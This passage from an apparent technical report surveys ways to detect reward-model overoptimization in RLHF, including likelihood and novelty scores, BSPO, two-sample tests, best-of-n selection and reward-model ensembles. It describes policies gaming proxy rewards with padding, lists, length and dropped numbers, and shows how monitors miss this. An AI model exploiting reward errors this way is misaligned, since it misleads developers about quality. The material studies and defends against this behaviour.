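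In the two-token example, the entropy is 0.72 bits per token, and the average surprisal over 100 tokens varies around it with a standard deviation of 0.08 bits. A policy that always takes the likelier token has an average surprisal of 0.32 bits, five standard deviations below the entropy. At 25 tokens, the gap is only 2.5 standard deviations, so the score works better on long responses. Developers can compute average surprisal and average entropy on the current policy's responses, using the reference policy's probabilities, and use the difference as a two-sided score.

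#### Length

The total log-likelihood of a response falls with every token. If tokens average −0.5 nats each under the reference policy, a 120-token response has a log-likelihood of −60 and a 200-token response has −100. A score based on the total would flag the longer response even if every sentence were ordinary. If training shortened responses to 80 tokens, the total would rise to −40 and the drift would look like a return to normal.

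Dividing by length causes a different problem. Suppose the policy writes the same 120 tokens and adds 80 tokens of stock phrases, with a log-probability of −0.2 nats per token. The total log-probability falls from −60 to −76, which makes the answer look less familiar, but the average per token rises from −0.5 to −0.38, which makes it look more familiar.

This kind of padding is realistic. Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF*, compared 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models before and after PPO on question answering and instruction following. After PPO, the answers were more detailed but also longer, more repetitive and less varied in syntax and meaning. A developer who scores responses by likelihood should therefore report length separately and compare responses of similar length.

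### Likelihood under the preference data

The reference policy's likelihood measures drift, but the reward model's accuracy depends on which responses its training data covered. Drift and coverage differ when the preference data come from several models. Dai and colleagues therefore also train the policy with their model of the preference data, which they used to separate supported responses from unsupported ones. They call this behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO).

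The same network also computes the reward, because it keeps the next-token output that a standard reward model discards. Its loss is the usual preference loss plus 0.01 times a next-token prediction loss on the preference data. The next-token output gives β(a|s), the estimated probability of token a after text s. This distribution is called the behavior policy, and β here does not mean the KL coefficient. Keeping the next-token output barely changed the reward model's accuracy at any of the three sizes tested.

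In the theory, a token is unsupported if β(a|s) = 0. A softmax output never reaches zero, so in practice the researchers use a threshold of 0.0001. Suppose that after "To improve your", β gives "sleep" a probability of 0.02 and "synergy" 0.00001. Then "sleep" is supported and "synergy" is not.

The threshold applies to each token, not the whole response. A 200-token answer in which every token has probability 0.001 would pass, although its total probability is 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. An ordinary answer could fail because of one rare surname. And because β comes from a pretrained model, it may support tokens learned in pretraining even if nothing similar appears in the preference data.

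#### The value floor

BSPO discourages unsupported tokens through the critic, the part of PPO that estimates the reward still to come. Normally, the critic's training target at each position is based on its estimate for the next position. After an unsupported token, BSPO sets the target to −15, which is below any reward the model can expect. BSPO does not change the reward model's score for the response.

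Suppose the critic predicts a final reward of 2 and the policy then writes an unsupported token. The critic's estimate drops by 17, and PPO counts the drop against the token. PPO also adds later changes in the estimate, multiplied by λ for each step of delay. If the estimate returned to 2 after the next token and λ were 0.95, the net penalty would be 17 − 0.95 × 17 = 0.85. The penalty's strength therefore depends on the floor, PPO's settings and how the critic generalizes.

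If values are exact and the threshold is exactly zero, BSPO leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged once the policy writes only those tokens. Repeated updates then provably improve the policy until it reaches the best supported policy. An uncertainty penalty doesn't guarantee this, because it can also lower the reward of good, familiar responses.

The floor's exact value mattered little. When the lowest reward was −10, floors of −10, −15, −20 and −25 gave similar training curves. The threshold mattered more. Thresholds from 0.000001 to 0.0001 worked, but gold reward improved more slowly at 0.001, which may reject acceptable tokens, and at 0.0000001, which may accept bad ones.

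#### Results against KL penalties and ensembles

The main experiments used proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with PPO with and without a KL penalty, a version of PPO that holds the proxy reward near a chosen limit, and two methods that each use an ensemble of four reward models. One ensemble method subtracts the variance of the scores, and the other takes the lowest score.

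Proxy reward rose under all methods, but gold reward eventually fell under most baselines. With BSPO, gold reward kept rising at all three proxy sizes and reached the highest level. The number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply in the baseline runs as overoptimization set in, but stayed low with BSPO.

The most useful comparison for judging scores is between BSPO and PPO with a KL penalty. At several penalty strengths, PPO's gold reward fell at divergences from the reference policy where BSPO's was still rising. Two policies can therefore be equally far from the reference policy and differ greatly in how accurately the reward model scores them. This comparison is also fairer than one with unpenalized PPO, because BSPO's published algorithm includes a KL penalty, so its advantage over unpenalized PPO doesn't come from token support alone.

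Response length again complicates the results. Plain PPO and the variance-penalizing ensemble produced answers near the maximum length, while BSPO's answers were of intermediate length. A method that only kept answers from getting very long might have gained part of the same advantage.

The researchers also ran a test without a gold model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the UltraFeedback preference dataset, had GPT-4o compare the policies' answers, and summarized the results as Elo scores.

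| Policy | Elo score | Win rate against the initial model |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 1178 | |
| PPO, step 79 | 1182 | 50.8% |
| PPO, step 158 | 1164 | 46.8% |
| Lowest of the ensemble, step 79 | 1202 | 53.2% |
| Lowest of the ensemble, step 158 | 1195 | 51.8% |
| BSPO, step 79 | 1225 | 57.5% |
| BSPO, step 158 | 1254 | 61.5% |

PPO improved slightly and then fell below its starting point, while BSPO kept improving. This test has no KL-penalized baseline, so it provides little evidence about how BSPO compares with the usual safeguard when the judge is not a gold model.

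### Two-sample tests on matched prompts

Developers who can't access probabilities can still compare responses using a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of examples come from the same distribution. *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2024) distinguishes this from single-instance detection, which judges one example at a time. The paper defines a test's power as the probability that it detects a difference when one exists.

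Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test to check whether companies that offer access to a language model have altered it. The test draws several responses to each prompt from the original model and from the company's service, and then measures their similarity. For each prompt, the distance is

average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

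This quantity is the maximum mean discrepancy. If responses in the first set have an average similarity of 0.5, those in the second 0.6, and pairs across the sets 0.4, the distance is 0.5 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.3. The test compares only responses to the same prompt and averages the distances over prompts, which gives a prompt-conditional score for a whole policy. It requires at least two responses per prompt from each policy, since a single response leaves no pair to compare within a set.

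The test measures similarity by counting the positions at which two responses have the same token. Gao, Liang and Guestrin used 25 prompts that asked models to continue Wikipedia passages in five languages, with answers of up to 50 tokens. With an average of 10 responses per prompt, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median power of 77.4% at a 5% false alarm rate. It was much weaker at detecting a switch to 16-bit arithmetic. It found that 11 of 31 commercial services differed from the published model.

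In one experiment that resembles policy drift, they fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples and compared it with the original. After 42 small update steps, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning data were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

The p-value is less useful in RLHF because every update changes the policy. Developers already know that the two response distributions differ, and a sensitive test will confirm it given enough responses. The distance between the distributions matters more. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) reports this distance as an effect size and computes the p-value with a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles responses between the two sets to see how large the distance gets by chance.

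The shuffling must stay within each prompt. *Don't Change My View* (2025) shuffles this way to detect changes to a service's hidden instructions. It embeds several responses to each question from before and after a possible change, compares the mean embeddings of the two groups, then repeatedly reassigns each question's responses to the two groups at random. With three responses per side, a single question allows only 20 assignments, and swapping the groups gives the same similarity, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.1. Ten questions allow about 10 trillion assignments.

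A test can only detect differences that affect its similarity measure. Counting the positions where two responses have the same token, for example, ignores which tokens occur together. Suppose the reference policy answers "Paris, certainly" half the time and "Lyon, perhaps" the other half, and the trained policy answers "Paris, perhaps" and "Lyon, certainly" equally often. Each word is as common at each position as before, so the measured distance between the policies is zero, although the trained policy sounds certain only when it is wrong. The measure can also exaggerate small changes. If the policy adds a two-word greeting, every later token moves by two positions, and otherwise identical answers will hardly match.

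An embedding would mostly ignore the greeting but might also miss the change in confidence. Tests on individual features are easier to interpret. *You've Changed* (2025) compares the distributions of linguistic features, such as sentiment, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In RLHF, developers could run such tests on length, list use, hedging phrases and agreement with the user. A significant result would identify which feature changed, but the tests would miss changes in features that developers hadn't chosen to test.

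### What each score costs and misses

The scores differ mainly in whether they need probabilities, additional samples or a trained model.

| Score | What developers need | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from reference responses | Several reference responses per prompt and a frozen encoder | Changes in how often the policy gives familiar answers |
| Log-ratio, averaged as KL | Probabilities from both policies | Whether a change is good, and rare extreme responses |
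| Low likelihood under π0 | Probabilities from π0 | Concentration on probable answers |
| Two-sided typicality | Probabilities from π0 and their entropy | Changes that leave the average log-likelihood the same |
| Token support | A reward model with a next-token output | New combinations of supported tokens |
| Two-sample test | Several responses per prompt from both policies | Differences that the similarity measure ignores |

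Developers need to sample reference responses only once for each prompt. Eight responses to each of 1,000 monitoring prompts require 8,000 generations, which they can reuse at every checkpoint. Computing probabilities takes one pass through each model per response. Developers can do this easily, but outside auditors may only be able to collect text.

Log-ratios and likelihoods can flag individual responses for a person to read. A two-sample test cannot, because its result describes the whole set.

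### Validating a score

A score that detects drift may still fail to predict the reward model's errors, so developers need to test it against a gold reward. A fair test uses a fixed set of held-out prompts and a series of checkpoints from the same run. At each checkpoint, the policy writes several responses to every prompt, and each response gets a reward-model score, a gold reward and a novelty score.

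The proxy and gold rewards need a common scale before their difference is meaningful. Bradley–Terry training leaves each prompt's offset arbitrary, so developers can subtract each model's average reward for the reference responses to that prompt, then divide by the standard deviation of that model's centered reference rewards. If a response is then 2.5 standard deviations above the reference average under the proxy and 1.0 under the gold model, its gap is 1.5.

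Plotting the average score against the average gap over training is a weak test, for the same reason as with AdvPO's uncertainty. The sharp increase in unsupported tokens in Dai and colleagues' baseline runs is this kind of weak evidence. Comparing responses to the same prompt at the same checkpoint removes both the trend over time and the differences between prompts.

Singhal and colleagues found that longer responses account for much of the reward gain in RLHF, so any score that rises with length may appear to predict errors. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.5 with the gap, and length has a correlation of 0.7 with both. The partial correlation, which holds length constant, is (0.5 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.02, so the score adds almost no information beyond length. Developers can also control for length by comparing responses within narrow length buckets, as described earlier.

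A useful score should beat two simple baselines, response length and the proxy reward itself. The proxy reward is a strong baseline because the gap includes it, so responses with high proxy rewards tend to have large gaps even on familiar text. Developers should choose thresholds and other settings on one set of prompts and report results on another.

The test also needs runs in which the responses change but the reward stays accurate, such as the one in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. A good measure of drift should rise in such a run, but a good predictor of reward errors should not. Testing only on runs that end in overoptimization would not distinguish the two.

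Finally, if the proxy and the gold model share a mistake, a score that correctly flags it would look wrong. People could check how often this happens by judging a sample of the responses on which the score and the measured gap disagree most.

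## Exploitation that stays inside familiar responses

Even a response-aware score that predicts reward errors well will miss some exploitation, because reward models also make mistakes on ordinary responses. Policy changes, unfamiliar responses, and overly high rewards can each occur without the other two.

### Drift, novelty and reward error

Drift is a property of the whole policy, while novelty and reward error are properties of single responses. A response is novel if it is unlike the reference data, and its reward error is how far the proxy reward is above or below its true reward.

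Suppose the reference policy answers recipe questions with numbered steps 40% of the time and in prose otherwise. The preference data contain plenty of both formats, and the reward model scores numbered steps slightly higher because people also slightly prefer them. Training raises that share to 70%. The policy has drifted, but none of its answers is novel and the reward model has made no error.

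Novelty can occur before any drift. Suppose the preference data come from older models that never used tables, but the supervised model sometimes puts train times in a table. People find the tables clear, and the reward model scores them accordingly. A novelty score would flag this harmless style at step 0.

Reward error can also occur on familiar responses. When asked how long to boil an egg, the reference policy gives a 200-word answer 30% of the time and a 60-word answer otherwise. The long answer is familiar because the preference data contain thousands of 200-word answers. People prefer the short answer by half a point on the Bradley–Terry scale, but the proxy scores the long one a point higher because it overrates length.

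Training then exploits this error without producing unfamiliar answers. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives the long answer 76% of the time. Proxy reward rises by 0.46, gold reward falls by 0.23, and the KL divergence is 0.45 nats. The log-ratio measures this change in the policy but not whether it is an improvement.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give a formula that covers this case. At the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, the change in gold reward for a prompt is

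Cov( gold(x,y), exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z ), with y drawn from π0(y|x)

Here Z is the reference policy's average of exp(r/β). Gold reward falls if the proxy tends to give more weight to the reference policy's worse responses. Developers could therefore forecast the fall before training by scoring reference responses with both reward models. When β is small, a few very high-scoring responses dominate the average, so the forecast needs many samples.

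### The argument from novelty to error

The case for using a novelty score as an alarm for exploitation rests on four premises:

1. The reward model is accurate on responses like its training data.
2. It is inaccurate on responses unlike them.
3. The novelty score is high for the responses on which the model is inaccurate.
4. Optimization gains undeserved reward by moving to unfamiliar responses.

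If all four held, a high score would signal exploitation and a low score would mean that developers could trust the reward.

Unfamiliar responses do not always cause errors. The reward model may extrapolate correctly, as with the train tables, or lose only some of its accuracy, as it did on LeVine and colleagues' translated summaries. It may also underrate an unfamiliar response, in which case the policy loses a good answer but gets no undeserved reward.

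The score may also measure the wrong differences. An answer that credits Superman to Bob Kane, who co-created Batman, may have nearly the same embedding as a correct one. Switching from British to American spelling could change the embedding more without affecting the answer's quality.

The other two premises, that familiar responses are safe and that exploitation requires unfamiliar ones, matter more here because they would justify trusting a low score.

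### Ten rewards for one plain answer

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, tested how much a reward depends on chance. They trained ten reward models with the same settings on the same data, about 50,000 preference pairs, and had each one score the same answer to the question of who created Superman. The answer names Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster and mentions the character's first appearance in June 1938. The ten scores varied widely, even though the question and answer are both ordinary.

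The same happened on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The researchers computed the variance of the ten scores for the preferred response in each pair. The median variance was above 3 on all four test sets, a standard deviation of at least 1.7 points.

Some of this spread is harmless because each prompt's reward offset is arbitrary. The researchers therefore also measured the reward difference between the preferred and rejected responses. This difference varied between models too, so the models differed by more than these offsets.

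The ten models differ only in their output layers. The researchers trained one 2-billion-parameter model, froze it and fitted ten linear output layers on top, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total. Ten fully separate models would probably disagree more. Because all ten share the embedding φ(x,y), a novelty score computed from it is identical for all of them, even though their rewards differ.

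Disagreement shows that some of the scores must be wrong, but not which ones or how to use that information. Banerjee and Gopalan weighted the KL penalty by the variance of the reward and trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue film reviews by up to 10 tokens. They proved that, in a simplified setting, this weighting makes a policy less likely to end up worse than the reference policy. The reference policy averaged 0.19 on a larger reward model, ordinary PPO 0.34 and the cautious method 0.22. The cautious policies varied less but lost most of PPO's gain. If both sets of results are roughly normally distributed, the reported means and variances imply that about 39% of the cautious policies scored below the reference average, against 27% of the ordinary ones.

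### Selecting the highest score

Optimization favors errors in the proxy reward even when every response comes from the reference policy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n sampling to an auction. The highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most, so the winner tends to overpay. Similarly, the response with the highest proxy reward tends to be one the proxy overrates.

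Suppose, as in the noise model described earlier, that gold reward and reward error are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 10 responses then has an average proxy reward of 2.18, of which 1.09 is error, and the best of 100 has an average of 3.55, of which 1.77 is error. If neither quality nor error is related to a response's novelty, winners and losers have the same distribution of novelty scores. Novelty then separates them with an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance, even though the proxy heavily overrates the winners.

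Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a limit on this effect. If the errors have variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, selecting the best of K candidates overstates quality by at most √(2v·log K) on average, apart from any offset shared by all responses to the prompt. For K = 100 in the example, the limit is 3.03, and it keeps growing slowly as K increases.

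In the example, gold reward still rises with n, but it can also fall without any unfamiliar text. Suppose a response's quality equals its proxy rank, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, except that the top 5% are worthless. The reference policy writes these worthless responses one time in twenty, so they are hardly novel. Average quality rises from 0.45 with one sample to 0.62 with four, then falls to 0.39 with 16 and 0.18 with 32, because the sample with the highest proxy score is increasingly likely to come from the top 5%.

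Khalaf and colleagues prove that this shape is typical. For any true reward that is bounded and never negative, the average under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for that turning point. It needs responses with both a proxy reward and a true reward, so it relies on fresh quality judgements rather than novelty.

### Low training error, high regret

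Testing the reward model more thoroughly may not rule out such errors. In a summary of their paper for the ICML conference, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a low average error in the reward model cannot guarantee a good policy. They measure a policy by its regret, which is its shortfall in true reward compared with the best policy, scaled so that the best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has 1.

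They call a training distribution safe if every reward model with a small enough average error on it leads to a policy with low regret. A distribution that gives every prompt–response pair some probability is safe if the permitted error is small enough, but that error shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest pair. Some 200-token responses have a probability of around 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, so no real reward model could meet the requirement.

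For any fixed average error in the reward model, a training distribution is unsafe if some bad policy produces only responses that the distribution barely covers. Suppose a harmful style of answer makes up 0.1% of the training data. The reward model is exact on everything else but overrates this style by slightly more than the full range of true rewards. Its average error is about 0.1% of that range, yet the policy that maximizes its reward produces only harmful answers in that style. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space.

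Adding training data in the harmful style fixes that style but not others. If the permitted error is 1% and there are 100 bad policies whose responses never overlap, the responses of at least one policy must make up 1% of the data or less, so no training distribution is safe.

A KL penalty does not remove the problem. Fluri and colleagues' theorem for RLHF assumes that the reference policy gives every response some probability and that each prompt has at least one bad response that the reference policy is very unlikely to write. Under these assumptions, comparisons of the reference policy's responses are unsafe for any mix of prompts, meaning that a reward model can have low average error on them and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose the reference policy writes a bad response with probability e⁻²⁰ and the reward model scores it 10 points above all the others. With a KL coefficient of β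 = 0.5, the optimal policy writes it half the time. This mistake adds about 0.00000002 points to the reward model's average error, and a test set would almost certainly not contain the response.

This worst-case result shows that a reward model with such an error exists, not that training is likely to produce one. The researchers note that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and they call their results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

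The theorem also gives some support to response-aware scores. The bad response in the example is extremely rare under the reference policy, so a low-likelihood score would flag it. An embedding distance might miss it, because a rare response can resemble common ones, as the wrong name for Superman's creator does.

### Heavy tails and dependent errors

The KL penalty fails more severely under the heavy-tailed rewards that Kwa and colleagues study. The table shows why by comparing two reference policies. A response scores above x with probability 1/x³ under the heavy-tailed policy and e^(−x) under the light-tailed one. In each row, the new policy raises the probability of scoring above a threshold t to 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. Average proxy reward rises by about 15 points in the heavy-tailed case and 10 in the light-tailed one.

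| Threshold t | Probability of scoring above t after training | KL divergence, heavy tail (nats) | KL divergence, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the policy can achieve the same gain with arbitrarily little KL divergence by choosing a higher threshold, whereas with a light tail the divergence stays near 10 nats. If the extreme responses are no better than average, the whole gain is reward error. In the last row, 99.9% of responses still come from the old distribution.

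Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without bound if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. The open reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, yet Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality.

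They give an example of the harm that dependence between quality and error can cause. Quality has a standard normal distribution. The error has a variance of 4 when quality lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the reward model is unbiased. But a proxy reward of 6 is far more likely to come from middling quality and a large error than from a quality of 6. However high the developer sets the threshold for proxy reward, the responses that exceed it have an average quality below 1. A novelty score may not flag responses of such ordinary quality.

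### Ensembles that share errors

Reward models trained alike can disagree, so averaging several might cancel their errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how far this works. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times on preference data for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

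The 25 models performed similarly on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Their rankings of responses also diverged further during reinforcement learning, so disagreement between models reflected some of the drift.

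Reward model ensembles helped, especially when their members had different pretraining seeds. In best-of-n sampling on summaries, those picked by a single large reward model beat the supervised model's 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. Averaging five models that shared a pretraining seed raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%.

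Averaging the scores of an ensemble of reward models did not remove the errors they all made. On a dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data, but about half of the policy's answers after reinforcement learning against the ensemble. On a summarization task, summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the source text. On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims contains fewer mistakes.

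The lists show why a novelty score can miss this. One response in twelve in the preference data was a list, so a single list was not unusual, but the policy wrote them unusually often. Eisenstein and colleagues explain the ensemble's failure differently. They think the policy moves into regions far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way. That may well be true of the summaries, which became much longer than those in the preference data.

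Afrin and Shihab's 2026 paper works out what an ensemble can and cannot detect. Suppose J reward models have errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between the errors of any two models is ρ. Then

variance of the average error = σ² · ( 1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J )

average disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ) · (J − 1)/J

With five models, σ² = 1 and independent errors, the average error has a variance of 0.2 and the disagreement is 0.8. Raising the correlation between errors to 0.8 raises the variance to 0.84 and lowers the disagreement to 0.16, so the models agree much more but their average is much less accurate. The shared error can't be determined from the scores alone, because adding a point to every model's error and subtracting a point from the true quality leaves all the scores unchanged.

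In one test, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. In another, five reward models chose among 32 answers that a small language model gave to each of 120 grade-school mathematics questions. At least one answer was correct for 37% of the questions, but choosing by the five models' average score picked a correct one for only 10%. Combining five models overstated quality less than using one and picked correct answers slightly more often. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not clearly improve on the plain average.

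Monteiro Paes and colleagues are more optimistic. They prove that, under what they call mild assumptions, a policy trained against the average of n reward models approaches the ideal reward at a rate of 1/√n, which is the rate one would expect if the models' errors cancel. But if each model's error has standard deviation σ and the errors have a correlation of ρ with each other, the standard deviation of the average error never falls below σ√ρ, however many models the developer adds.

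Shared errors also appear when language models are the judges. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a 2026 paper, a policy was trained on mathematics questions with rewards from an ensemble of evaluators. Its accuracy improved at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The policy had learned reasoning patterns that most evaluators endorsed even though the solutions were wrong. The same thing happened with a single evaluator.

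### Why response-aware scores still help

Novelty is still useful because reward models are usually more accurate near their training data. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, the proxy disagreed with the gold model on 24.1% of supported pairs and 41.9% of unsupported ones.

At those rates, if 30% of the policy's responses are unsupported, flagging all of them finds 43% of the disagreements. That is better than checking 30% of responses at random, but it misses more than half of the disagreements, which are among the familiar responses. If 80% are unsupported, flagging them finds 87% of the disagreements, but flagging four responses in five does not narrow the search much. A response-aware score is therefore most useful early in training, when unfamiliar responses are still a minority, and it needs to be combined with other checks throughout training.

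### Checks for familiar responses

Tests for known biases take the least effort. Before policy training starts, developers can give the reward model matched pairs that differ only in length, formatting, hedging or flattery. During training, they can compare how often each feature appears in the policy's responses and in the preference data. A rise in lists from 8% to 50% of responses would stand out, even though each list looks normal.

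Questions with checkable answers can reveal errors that nobody thought to test for, as accuracy on mathematics questions did in the meta-evaluation experiment.

For other requests, developers often use a larger model as the judge, but it can share the proxy's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies, and also PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those data. PaLM 2's judgements revealed more reward hacking. Judges can also disagree with each other. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, the scores of two judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics questions and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

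Fresh human labels are the most direct check. Developers can sample the current policy's responses, including those with low novelty scores, and ask people to compare each one with the reference policy's answer to the same prompt. They should take extra samples from the responses with the highest proxy rewards, since selection concentrates errors there. They can then compare people's choices with the reward model's predictions. In the boiled-egg example, the reward model predicts that people would choose the long answer 73% of the time, but they would actually choose it 38% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is about 5 points, so a 35-point gap would be clear.
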